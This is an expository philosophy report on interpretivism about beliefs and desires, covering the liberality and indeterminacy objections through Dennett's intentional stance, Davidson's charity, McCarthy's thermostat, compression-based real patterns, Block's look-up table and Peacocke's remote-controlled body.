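# The liberality and indeterminacy objections to interpretivism about beliefs and desires

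## Interpretivism and the two objections to it

Interpretivism, also called "interpretationism", is a view in the philosophy of mind about what it is to have beliefs and desires. On this view, a person, animal or machine has a belief or desire if ascribing it is part of the best way of explaining and predicting their behaviour. Critics who raise the liberality objection say that the view seems to count too many things as believers, including thermostats and stock markets. The indeterminacy objection is that, on this view, incompatible sets of beliefs and desires seem to fit the same behaviour equally well.

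Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes, or attitudes for short, because they are mental states directed at a proposition, such as believing that it will rain or wanting to stay dry. These states have some features that need explaining. A belief can be false, and a desire can be for something that does not exist. Attitudes also lead to action only in combination. Someone who believes that it will rain may go back for an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, or put away the hose if she wants wet soil for her garden. And people constantly ascribe attitudes to one another, mostly successfully, while knowing almost nothing about one another's brains.

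A theory of attitudes therefore has to say what makes something a believer at all, and what makes it believe one thing rather than another. The worry about thermostats concerns the first question, and the worry about ties concerns the second.

### The ideal interpreter

Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, finds the view in the writings of Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, and states it with the help of an imaginary figure, the Ideal Interpreter. She is an idealised human being, whose concentration never lapses and who makes no mistakes in applying the methods of interpretation. With her knowledge spelled out, the thesis for belief runs:

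> x believes that p if and only if an ideal interpreter who knew all of x's behaviour, all of x's dispositions to behave and x's surroundings would ascribe to x the belief that p.

The thesis applies to desire in the same way. x has every attitude that the interpreter would ascribe to x, and no others. She must not know any of x's attitudes at the start, since that would make the thesis trivial. For the same reason, her data must consist of movements and sounds, not promises or refusals, which already involve beliefs and intentions.

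An example from Byrne shows why the interpreter needs to know dispositions as well as behaviour. A walker notices a rabbit sitting still in long grass, gives no sign of it, and forgets it before the walk is over. The walker briefly believes a rabbit is there, but moves exactly like someone who never saw it. If a rabbit hunter had come down the path a moment after the sighting, the walker, who is helpful and dislikes rabbits, would have pointed it out. An interpreter who knows only what happened will miss this belief.

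Byrne, who rejects interpretivism, objects that the repair leaves the thesis without support from facts about real interpretation, because no neighbour or anthropologist knows what people would have done beyond what they observe, as this interpreter does. An interpretivist might answer that the interpreter is only a way of specifying which facts determine what someone believes. Byrne would count that as a different view, closer to the philosopher David Lewis's. Lewis asked how the physical facts about a person determine the person's attitudes, not how anyone could find them out. The two objections arise on either reading.

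Interpretivism resembles behaviourism but is distinct from it. A crude behaviourist might identify the belief that snow is white with a disposition to produce the sentence "snow is white". As Byrne points out, such a theory does not need an interpreter, because anyone with a dictionary could work out the belief from the disposition. The interpretivist's interpreter has no such dictionary. She must weigh the whole pattern of behaviour, and she has beliefs herself, so interpretivism does not reduce belief to something else. It does imply that attitudes cannot differ without some physical difference in the subject or its surroundings, since otherwise the interpreter would have no ground for interpreting differently.

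### Dennett's stances and Davidson's charity

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Taking the physical stance means predicting its behaviour from its physical make-up, the influences on it and the laws of physics. A cook does this in a modest way when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Taking the design stance means ignoring the make-up and assuming that the thing will behave as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, although the prediction fails if somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium. Taking the intentional stance means treating the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

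The intentional stance comes with a recipe:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same considerations.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Dennett's working rule for beliefs is to ascribe to a system every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special history, which consists mainly of true beliefs. For example, a man who mistakenly believes that there is a snake on the barstool also believes, correctly, that he is sitting in a bar, close to a barstool. For people, the basic desires are familiar ones such as survival, food and comfort. The interpreter starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as the case requires.

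One of Dennett's examples illustrates the method's power. An onlooker hears a woman on the telephone ask whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and then tell the caller to pick up a bottle of wine. The onlooker can predict that a car will stop on the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. Making the same prediction from physics would require calculating, among a great many other things, how the car will brake to avoid a collision at a junction five miles away.

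Dennett claims that to believe that p is nothing more than to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts, and for which the most predictive interpretation includes the belief that p. Belief is still objective on this view, because whether the stance would succeed doesn't depend on whether anyone chooses to adopt it.

Davidson came to interpretation from the study of language. His "radical interpreter" meets a speaker of an unknown language and observes which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. What a person holds true depends both on what the words mean and on what the person believes, so the interpreter must work out two unknowns from one body of evidence. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is rational and has beliefs more or less like her own. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas present the principle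 in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* as a method for holding one unknown steady while studying the other. If the speaker says "Es regnet" while it is raining nearby, the speaker probably believes that it is raining, and the words probably mean that.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle of charity into coherence and correspondence. Roughly, the interpreter is to find the speaker's beliefs consistent with one another, and responsive to the same things in the world as the interpreter's own. The aim is to make the speaker intelligible, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* notes that ascribing a false belief sometimes does this better than ascribing a true one. In *Charity Goes Deep*, Avramides (2025) takes Davidson's lesson to be that charity is not optional. An interpreter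 who gave it up could not treat the speaker's sounds as speech that expresses beliefs.

Byrne describes Dennett's interpreter as "homely", because she uses everyday methods of working out what others think, and Davidson's as closer to a scientifically minded visitor in a strange land. The visitor starts from data about which sentences speakers hold true, and these may be less austere than they look, since holding a sentence true is already an attitude. A difference that matters more for the two objections is that Davidson's method needs a speaker, whereas Dennett's test is predictive success, which he applies even to clams, which keep their shells shut while they "believe" that danger is about. The objection that interpretivism ascribes attitudes to too many things is therefore more serious for Dennett's version, while the objection that interpretations can tie applies to both.

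### Functionalism, and why interpretivism appeals

The main rival to interpretivism is functionalism, the view that an attitude is an inner state with the right causal role. For a functionalist, the belief that it will rain is an inner state that dark clouds and forecasts tend to cause and that, together with a desire to stay dry, tends to make a person take an umbrella. Neurons could play this role, and perhaps so could silicon chips or the members of a committee. Functionalism, like interpretivism, therefore does not require a brain or any particular material. Both views share this advantage over older theories that identified each type of belief with a type of brain state.

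Interpretivists and functionalists disagree about pairs of systems that would behave alike in every possible circumstance but work differently inside. If the interpreter's evidence is behaviour and dispositions to behave, she has to ascribe the same attitudes to both systems. A functionalist can also examine their internal workings and conclude that only one has the states required for those attitudes.

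Dennett separated two empirical claims. The first is that human behaviour contains a real pattern, which talk of beliefs and desires captures. The second is that a roughly matching pattern in the brain produces it, with states built up from parts much as sentences are built from words (the "language of thought" hypothesis). He thought the first claim certain and some loose version of the second likely, and he did not take doubt about the brain as a reason to doubt that people have beliefs. Functionalists have more reason to worry about the brain, because on their view ascriptions of beliefs and desires are false if no inner states have the corresponding causal roles, however well the ascriptions predict behaviour.

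Much of the appeal of interpretivism comes from its fit with ordinary practice. People ascribe beliefs to strangers, infants and dogs on the basis of what they do, without seeming to assume anything about the brain. Byrne grants that the view, if true, would also solve the old problem of how anyone can know that other people have minds. But Byrne could find no clear argument for it in Dennett or Davidson, and the fit with practice falls well short of one. People could be using behaviour as evidence of something internal, as a doctor uses a cough as evidence of a virus.

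### The objections

The liberality objection, also called overgeneration, concerns what has attitudes at all.

1. If interpretivism is true, then anything whose behaviour an ideal interpreter would explain and predict by ascribing attitudes has those attitudes.
2. An ideal interpreter would explain and predict the behaviour of some thermostats, markets and crowds by ascribing attitudes.
3. Those thermostats, markets and crowds have no attitudes.
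4. Therefore interpretivism is false.

Interpretivists can resist premise 2 by raising the standard for a successful interpretation. Dennett, for example, excludes lecterns because ascribing attitudes to a lectern yields no predictions that we did not already have. Interpretivists can also deny premise 3 and accept that some surprising things have beliefs, or they can add a condition to the simple biconditional.

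The indeterminacy objection concerns which attitudes a believer has.

1. If interpretivism is true, then nothing beyond the ideal interpreter's best interpretation settles what someone believes and wants.
2. For some believers, two incompatible interpretations fit all the behaviour and all the dispositions equally well, and no other interpretation fits better.
3. So if interpretivism is true, nothing settles which of the two sets of attitudes these believers have.
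4. Something does settle it: they have one set and lack the other.
5. Therefore interpretivism is false.

### Not knowing, and there being nothing to know

Whether premise 4 is right depends on the distinction between underdetermination by evidence and indeterminacy, which are easy to confuse. In underdetermination, the evidence fits more than one hypothesis, but a fact makes one of them true. For example, a detective's evidence may fit two suspects, so the detective does not know who committed the crime, but one of them did. In indeterminacy, there is no such fact for better evidence to reveal.

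The distinction was central to a dispute between the philosopher W. V. O. Quine and the linguist Noam Chomsky, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Quine imagined a translator who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The translations "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit-part" both fit everything the speaker says and does. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. Chomsky objected that every theory goes beyond its evidence, including theories in physics, and that nobody infers from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the point, because two translators could agree on a complete theory of the physical world and still ascribe different beliefs to the same speaker. On Quine's principles, if the physical facts do not settle which translator is right,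 no other facts do.

Quine's argument depends on which physical facts count, and he admitted only dispositions to verbal behaviour. A functionalist will object that this leaves out facts about inner states, which are also physical and may decide between interpretations that fit the behaviour equally well. The functionalist can therefore treat a tie in behaviour as ordinary underdetermination. The interpretivist is in a harder position, because the ideal interpreter already knows all the behaviour and all the dispositions. If two interpretations still tie, no further behaviour could decide between them.

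Davidson accepted some indeterminacy and thought it harmless. Suppose someone calls emeralds "blue". One interpreter takes her to mean green by the word and to believe, correctly, that emeralds are green. Another takes her to mean blue and to believe, wrongly, that emeralds are blue. Davidson held that no fact settles which interpreter is right, and compared the choice to choosing between Fahrenheit and centigrade. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a formula converts any Fahrenheit reading into a centigrade one that reports the same temperature, whereas the two interpreters disagree about whether the woman has made a mistake. Davidson's defender has to say that the meanings and beliefs describe her only when taken together.

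Dennett rejects premise 4 more bluntly. When people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe, although it remains an objective fact that two interpretations do about equally well. He expected ties between radically different interpretations to be negligible in practice for creatures as complex as human beings. He cited the computer scientist John McCarthy's comparison with ciphers, in which a longer coded text is less likely to have two unrelated decipherments. This expectation is reasonable for people, but much less so for systems that do only a few things.

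Lewis attacked premise 2. He allowed that mild indeterminacy would survive, but if two radically different sets of attitudes ever satisfied every constraint on interpretation, he would conclude that some constraint was missing. His reply suggests answering both objections by adding a realist constraint, which is a condition that a system must meet to have attitudes, whoever interprets it. Two candidates recur in the literature. Under a rationality threshold, a system's attitudes must fit the evidence, each other and its actions to some minimum degree. Under an internal-representation constraint, the system must have inner states that carry the ascribed content and help to cause its behaviour.

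The rationality threshold stays close to interpretivism, since charity already involves looking for rationality, but two interpretations can both meet it. The internal-representation constraint might decide between them, but adopting it would concede a good deal to the functionalist. The rest of this report applies both objections and both constraints to nine cases, from a lectern to a chat assistant.

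## The lectern and the thermostat

The intentional stance perfectly predicts the behaviour of a lectern. In *True Believers*, which he delivered as a lecture, Dennett treats the lectern in the room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would not move, and the lectern doesn't move. If this kind of predictive success were enough for having beliefs and desires, everything would have them.

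Dennett gives two reasons for excluding the lectern. The ascription adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing. The interpreter also chose the belief and the desire to fit that knowledge, with no principle to guide the choice. If someone had pushed the lectern to the door, the same interpreter could have said it wanted to be by the door. Its stillness also fits different attitudes, such as a wish to leave combined with a belief that the floor will give way at the first step. An interpreter who followed Dennett's recipe would not ascribe either set of attitudes, because a lectern has no senses to give it information and no obvious interests for the information to bear on.

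McCarthy, who made the comparison with ciphers, reached the same conclusion about stones by a different rule, one that does not depend on what anyone knew beforehand. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) compares whole sets of ascribed beliefs. If one set is only part of another and still accounts for everything the thing does, he prefers the smaller set. A stone does nothing, so the empty set accounts for all its behaviour, and the stone has no beliefs.

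### Three beliefs and a goal

McCarthy was more willing to ascribe beliefs to thermostats. His example turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo or even whether the heat is on. The thermostat also doesn't need the concept of being too cold. The words "too cold" are part of our language, and nothing inside the thermostat has to correspond to each of them.

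McCarthy judges an ascription as a whole. The beliefs should be consistent, include the obvious consequences of other beliefs in the set, and change in reasonable ways, such as through observation. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. The thermostat's beliefs meet these standards well enough, although McCarthy admits that the benefit is modest, since engineers understand thermostats without them, and that he chose the example partly to provoke. Ascribing beliefs to computer programs is more useful. Even someone with a complete listing of a program may be unable to observe its current state, or may find that a simulation runs a billion times too slowly, and may do better by asking what the program believes. McCarthy does not use complexity as the test, since a car is more complex than a thermostat but it is hard to say what a car would believe.

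He also put such talk to practical use. When the upstairs of his house grew too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; a stuck valve had prevented a controller from shutting off the flow of hot water.

The philosopher John Searle once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy listed three. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints Searle's account of the exchange, in which he professes to admire McCarthy's courage. Searle replied that such ascriptions are metaphors. He argued that we naturally say an automatic door "knows" when to open because our tools are extensions of our purposes, but that we can infer nothing about the door from this. Real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational, and a thermostat's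 states are none of these. Searle held that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, and that any theory that denies this is false. He added that if most of the machines in a room had beliefs, such a theory could no longer explain how a mind differs from a thermostat or a liver.

McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that he did not ascribe beliefs to telephones, light switches and calculators. In his view, we should ascribe beliefs to a system only when doing so is the best way to express what someone knows about it. For example, an adult can tell a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking that the room is too hot, and the child can work out what will happen to the furnace. McCarthy compared the thermostat's beliefs with the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number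 system if collections never had more than one member, but number systems still include 0 and 1.

This disposes of the charge that minds would be everywhere. It is a weaker answer to the charge of metaphor, because a useful description need not be literally true. An electrician advising Dennett on how to protect a water pump told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best one. The advice was useful, but few people would conclude that lightning has desires. McCarthy (1983) himself quotes a similar case from the instructions for an electric blanket, according to which a control on a cold window sill will "think" that the entire room is cold. The manufacturer's quotation marks support Searle. But Searle simply asserts his starting point, and requiring a believer to be capable of dogmatic or nervous beliefs might also exclude many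 animals. Neither McCarthy nor Searle explains when a useful ascription is also true.

### More sensors, fewer interpretations

Dennett argues that even "the room is too cold" credits the thermostat with too much, since it has no concept of heat. He reduces the ascription to a schema in which the thermostat can believe that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F it should do K. The mechanism controls the temperature of a room when it is attached to a thermometer and a boiler. The same mechanism would control the water level in a tank if it were attached to a float and a valve instead, and with other attachments it could control the speed of a train. Nothing in the mechanism favours one reading over the others, and its belief is about a particular boiler only because a wire connects the mechanism to that boiler.

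Dennett then gives the thermostat an eye that can recognize shivering people and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. It learns enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. The state that was once merely "the A is too F" can now result from the sight of shivering people or from the date, and it can lead to a fuel order as well as a signal to the boiler. Anyone who still wanted to read that state as a belief about a water tank would have to explain how shivering people and Winnipeg are relevant to the tank. In Dennett's more formal terms, the additions shrink the class of satisfactory models, which are assignments of subject matter on which the device's states and the transitions between them all make sense. Eventually only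 one model remains in practice, although in principle there is always more than one.

The two objections are connected. The simple thermostat has so few links to its surroundings that it is doubtful whether it has beliefs and unclear what those beliefs would be. Extra links make it a better candidate for having beliefs and also narrow down what they could be. An interpretivist can therefore hope that wildly different interpretations will fit equally well only for systems that are weak candidates for having beliefs and desires anyway.

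For ties that remain, McCarthy's rule is that a machine believes something only if every reasonably good ascription includes that belief. He mentions an alternative account of his thermostat, on which it has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and says it is not clear which account is better. Under his rule, the thermostat can still believe that the room is too cold, because that belief follows obviously from the two beliefs in the alternative account.

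Some ambiguity remains even for people. Dennett borrows Hilary Putnam's imaginary planet, Twin Earth, which matches Earth in every detail except that what its inhabitants call water has a different chemical make-up. A person moved there would notice nothing, just as the control mechanism cannot distinguish a room from a tank. The person's surroundings have to determine which boiler, or which liquid, the beliefs are about. But Twin Earth has to be almost a replica of Earth to deceive a person, whereas a thermostat could be moved between radically different environments without detecting the change.

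The hope has limits, because extra sensors reduce ambiguity only about subject matter. Two interpreters can agree that someone's attitudes concern the weather and still disagree about how beliefs and desires combine to produce the behaviour. Dennett's experiment also counts the possible interpretations of the device's internal states, which a test of predictive success was supposed to leave aside. He accepts that the test severely constrains the inner constitution of a believer, since simple machinery could not behave so flexibly. But on his view we first find that the intentional stance works for something, and then try to interpret some of its inner states as representations. A functionalist would say that the stance works because the representations are there.

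### Added for whom?

Dennett excludes the lectern because ascribing beliefs to it adds no predictive power, but how much an ascription adds depends on what the predictor already knows. Someone who knows little about machinery may predict a thermostat better by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees, while an engineer who understands the mechanism gains nothing. The thermostat would then have beliefs relative to the first person but not the second, a result that Dennett rejects as intolerable, though his earlier work had pointed toward it. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes a definition on which the success of the stance is a pragmatic matter, separate from whether the object really has beliefs.

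The philosopher Robert Nozick pressed the difficulty by imagining Martians who find people as simple as engineers find thermostats. They follow Wall Street particle by particle and can predict, days ahead, the ink marks that will record the closing Dow Jones average. Ascribing beliefs to stockbrokers would not help them predict anything more. Stockbrokers therefore have no beliefs, at least for Martians, by the test that excluded the lectern.

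Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. They can predict the exact movements of a broker's fingers as he dials and the vibrations of his vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But the broker could have placed the order in indefinitely many other ways with the same effect on the market. Someone who doesn't see this has missed a pattern in the events, just as someone who doesn't realise that different spark plugs would do the same job hasn't understood the engine.

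The overheard telephone call about the boss and the bottle of wine comes from the same discussion, where the onlooker is an Earthling competing with a Martian to predict what happens next. The Martian reaches the same prediction using physics and cannot see how the Earthling managed with so little information. A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford objected that the Martian could also have calculated that the Earthling would announce this prediction. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that a machine so isolated from the events had produced a true sentence about them.

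Dennett also argues that the Martians must already use the intentional stance on themselves, because they cannot observe, theorise and communicate without regarding themselves as having beliefs and desires. This shows that the Martians have these concepts, but leaves open whether they would lose anything by not applying them to people.

The reply about patterns is the better one, but it changes the condition. A Martian who can calculate what the broker will do can presumably also calculate what would have happened had he dialled with another finger. The Martian can then predict every particular event, actual or possible. He only lacks a way of grouping events, because he doesn't class all those different movements together as orders for shares. Instead of extra predictions, the condition now requires a regularity in the behaviour that talk of beliefs and desires picks out, whoever is observing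 it.

### Patterns as short descriptions

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, made this idea measurable. A pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item. If no shorter description preserves the data, they have no pattern. He illustrated this with six pictures of 900 dots each. The same program produced them all by printing ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, with different amounts of noise. The stripes are obvious at 1 per cent noise, but at 50 per cent they are gone and no description is shorter than the complete list.

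A smaller example shows the bookkeeping. Suppose that someone records whether a heater is on (1) or off (0) in each of 64 successive quarter-hours:

```
11110111 00000000 11111111 00100000
11111111 00000000 10111111 00000000
```

Sending this record digit by digit takes 64 bits. But the heater nearly follows a rule, eight quarter-hours on and eight off, with exceptions at positions 5, 27 and 50. If the sender and the receiver share a numbered list of 256 rules, the sender can name the rule in 8 bits and then list the three exceptions.

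| Part of the message | Bits |
|---|---|
| The rule | 8 |
| The number of errors, from 0 to 15 | 4 |
| Three positions, at 6 bits each | 18 |
| Total | 30 |

Thirty bits is less than 64, so the pattern is real despite the errors. With eight errors the message would take 60 bits. With nine it would take 66, so this way of writing it would save nothing, but the pattern would still be there because a shorter code exists. There are about 27.5 billion ways to place nine errors among 64 positions, so numbering them all takes 35 bits per message, and the whole message takes 47. The criterion therefore requires only that a shorter description exist, whether or not anyone can devise it.

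Patterns also fade gradually. Geometry Matters shows six checkerboard images by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, each 65 kilobytes before compression. As the noise increases across the images, the compressed files grow from 1 kilobyte to 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65.

In an interpreter's description of a person, attitudes take the place of the rule, and lapses of memory or reasoning take the place of the errors. The shorter description exists even if the Martians never use it, so the question "added for whom?" no longer arises.

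Unfortunately, the lectern now counts as a believer again. A record of whether it moved in each quarter-hour is a row of zeros, which compresses better than a record of almost anything a person does. If the record is long enough, even the story about the centre of the civilised world is shorter than the record. To exclude the lectern, an interpretivist must add that the description in terms of attitudes has to do better than its rivals. The lectern is then excluded because "it never moves" is shorter. A thermostat also does badly in this comparison, because "on below 19 degrees, off above 21" covers its behaviour at least as briefly as any account of what it believes.

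But if ascriptions of attitudes must do better than every possible rival description, a future neuroscience with a shorter account of human behaviour would show that people never had beliefs. If they need only do better than the descriptions available now, whether people have beliefs again depends on what observers know. Neither result would suit Dennett, who holds that a person's behaviour can contain more than one objective pattern.

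Millhouse (2021) proposes a different criterion, based on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short program can compute the interpretation. Millhouse argues that this criterion commits its defender to a stronger realism than Dennett's does. But it doesn't obviously exclude thermostats, since a very short program could translate the bend of a thermostat's metal strip into "too hot", "too cold" or "OK".

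### A trace of belief, or a line

An interpretivist can accept that thermostats have a trace of what people have. Dennett sees "no magic moment" between the simple thermostat and a system that really represents the world around it. A household robot would have more demanding representations than a thermostat, and people have more demanding ones still. McCarthy (1983) likewise advised against treating minds as a yes-or-no matter. If a definition of mind included most human qualities, the machines of the day would not have minds, and we could not use everyday psychology to help us understand them. He preferred to take mental qualities one at a time and ask when it is useful to ascribe each.

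McCarthy holds that the thermostat believes without qualification that the room is too cold, though it has very few beliefs. Dennett holds that its states barely count as beliefs, partly because so little determines what they are about. Dennett's position is easier to defend, because he describes a true believer as a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts "reliably and voluminously", and a thermostat does too little for anyone to predict it voluminously. But on this reading Dennett has conceded much of what Searle wanted, since hardly anything remains of the claim that thermostats have beliefs in the sense that people do.

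The other option is to limit which things count as having beliefs and desires. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) proposes a "unity condition", under which concepts of belief and desire are legitimate only when they unify otherwise disparate episodes. He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. Since one kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, there is no need to say that the creature wants food. A different animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many kinds of stimulus. The situations in which it acts are united by the fact that it can do something there to get food, or that they resemble such situations closely enough to mislead it, and its movements are united by their tendency to bring it food. An observer who sees this can predict that the animal will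 go after a rabbit, even without knowing how it will do so.

The simple thermostat fails the condition, because a fall in temperature always closes the same switch. McCarthy could answer that belief talk unifies thermostats with different mechanisms, since the ascribed beliefs are the same for all of them. But describing each one as a device that turns on the heat when the room gets cold also unifies them, and requires only the design stance. Dennett's enriched thermostat would pass, because looking for shivering people, ordering fuel and checking the weather stripping have little in common except that they help to keep the room warm. Bennett grants that unity is a matter of degree, but points out that something can still have too little of it to meet the condition.

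The condition also helps us decide which attitudes to ascribe. A monkey that gives an alarm call might want its companions to believe that a leopard is nearby, or it might only want them to climb a tree. Bennett would look for calls in situations where the companions could use the information in some way other than climbing. He doesn't expect such evidence to settle every case, and he agrees with Dennett that where no evidence could decide between two beliefs, neither is the correct one.

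Bennett's line answers the liberality objection better than attributing a trace of belief to every thermostat, because it explains what the lectern and the thermostat lack without referring to anyone's ignorance. But it needs careful wording. Bennett sometimes contrasts the unity that beliefs and desires reveal with the lack of any unity in the animal's physiology. Taken strictly, this would mean that if biologists found a single brain mechanism behind all of an animal's food-seeking, they would have shown that the animal never wanted food. A functionalist would regard the same discovery as excellent evidence that it did. Bennett's more detailed formulation avoids this result by comparing only kinds of stimulus and kinds of movement, so a system can satisfy the condition whatever produces its movements.

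## The remote-controlled body and the look-up table

Raising the standard for a successful interpretation excludes thermostats fairly well, but it can't exclude a system that behaves exactly as a person would. In an objection to Dennett, Christopher Peacocke (1983) imagined a human body with no brain. A computer on Mars calculates how the body should move and controls its nerves by radio. Peacocke observed that we can predict this marionette's behavior from the intentional stance as reliably and voluminously as anyone's. By Dennett's test, the marionette therefore has beliefs and desires, although it seems to be only a puppet.

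### A reply for every remark

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, attacked a broader idea, that a capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says is enough for intelligence. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all. The idea descends from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block's counterexample is a machine that only retrieves its replies. Its programmers first list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which the machine's side makes sense. The machine then works as follows:

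1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

To make the replies convincing, the programmers have to imagine a specific person with a history, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha. An interpreter who knew what the machine would type in reply to any input would ascribe Aunt Bertha's beliefs to it. But Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun and stored it before the conversation began.

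Block supports this verdict with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and seems brilliant, until it turns out that he is copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. People then stop crediting Jones with the play, which suggests that even on the ordinary concept of intelligence, the way behaviour is produced can count against its being intelligent. Block thinks the machine's underlying fault is its elementary processing, not copying. If the same machine had come together by a cosmic accident, nobody would have thought up its puns, but it would be just as unintelligent.

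The argument extends beyond typing. Block imagines creatures whose eyes work like film cameras and pass on pictures made of black and white dots. At a given resolution there are only finitely many such pictures, and so only finitely many sequences of them in a given time. Programmers could in principle store a response to every sequence in a table and install it in a robot, which would then act in every situation as a person would. This robot is harder for an interpretivist to dismiss than the typing machine, because it has a full range of behaviour to interpret.

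### The size of the table

A short conversation of 2,000 characters, or about 350 words, can be typed with 30 symbols: the letters, a space and three punctuation marks. Each character can be any of the 30, so there are 30^2000 possible strings, or about 10^2954. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If each atom could store a whole conversation, there would be enough atoms to store every possible conversation of at most 54 characters, or about nine words.

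Most of these strings are gibberish, and the machine stores only those in which its own side makes sense. That still leaves a huge number, because the interrogator can type gibberish and the machine must have a sensible reply to it. If the interrogator types half the characters, there are 30^1000 possible inputs, or about 10^1477. In Block's smaller design, the conversations form a branching tree with one stored reply to each possible remark, but the tree still needs a branch for every input. He also suggests restricting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. The interrogator's 175 words could then still form about 10^513 sequences.

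| Quantity | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Strings of 2,000 characters over 30 symbols | 10^2954 |
| Strings in an hour-long test, on Block's rough assumptions | 10^1500 |
| Possible inputs of 1,000 characters | 10^1477 |
| Possible inputs of 175 words in Basic English | 10^513 |
| Atoms in the observable universe | 10^80 |

Block bases his own figure on the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour-long test takes about 100 sentences.

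Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. One possible system that has the capacity to reply sensibly but no intelligence refutes the claim that intelligence simply is that capacity. If someone instead proposes the connection as a law of human psychology, Block answers that the laws preventing the machine are laws of physics. In a world where matter was infinitely divisible, the look-up table might fit inside a head, and human psychology could be just as it is here.

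The same reasoning applies to Dennett's account of belief. It is a claim about what belief consists in, so it has to hold for possible systems as well as actual ones. An interpretivist could limit the claim to systems that the laws of physics allow. But then the theory would avoid counterexamples because those laws prevent anything from behaving like a person without elaborate machinery inside, and a functionalist could fairly reply that the machinery is what matters.

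The table's size does matter for evidence, because no such table could exist in our universe, so anything here that sustains a long conversation is doing more than looking up whole conversations. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* discusses the philosopher James Moor's proposal to treat passing a rigorous Turing test as strong but revisable evidence of intelligence. Someone who accepts this proposal can trust the test in practice and still deny that Block's machine is intelligent. The proposal helps people who ascribe attitudes more than it helps interpretivists, because it treats behaviour as a sign of something else.

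Dennett responded to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in 1978. He proposed counting a system as intelligent if it can reply sensibly and does so without an exponential explosion of search, in which every extra step multiplies the resources needed. Block answered that the restriction on search concerns internal processing and so concedes his main point.

Block added a dilemma. If the system need only postpone the explosion for long enough, a trimmed version of his machine might qualify, although the figures for Basic English suggest that trimming the vocabulary would not postpone it for long. If the system must avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because human thinking may also only postpone it. Block also mentions combining a few stored trees with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words,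 but such a hybrid would no longer be a pure look-up table, and the concession about internal processing stands either way.

One might also object that an ideal interpreter, who knows all the machine's dispositions, would know that it falls silent when its stored conversations run out. Block points out that no human being could keep up a conversation for five hundred years either. An opponent can reply that people could go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and nothing distracted them. But the opponent is then distinguishing memory from the mechanisms that process language, and so theorising about what goes on inside.

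### An agent on Mars

An interpretivist can reply to Peacocke that the interpretation is right about the attitudes and wrong only about where the agent is. The agent is on Mars, and the body is something like a remote limb. The interpreter's own data give this reply good support. If the signals change while the scene in front of the marionette stays the same, the body behaves differently, and if the link fails, it does nothing intelligent. So the computer and the body together have a person's dispositions, which the body alone lacks.

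Block makes a similar point about a two-way radio. It normally gives sensible replies to whatever someone says into it, but the capacity to make those replies belongs to the person at the other end.

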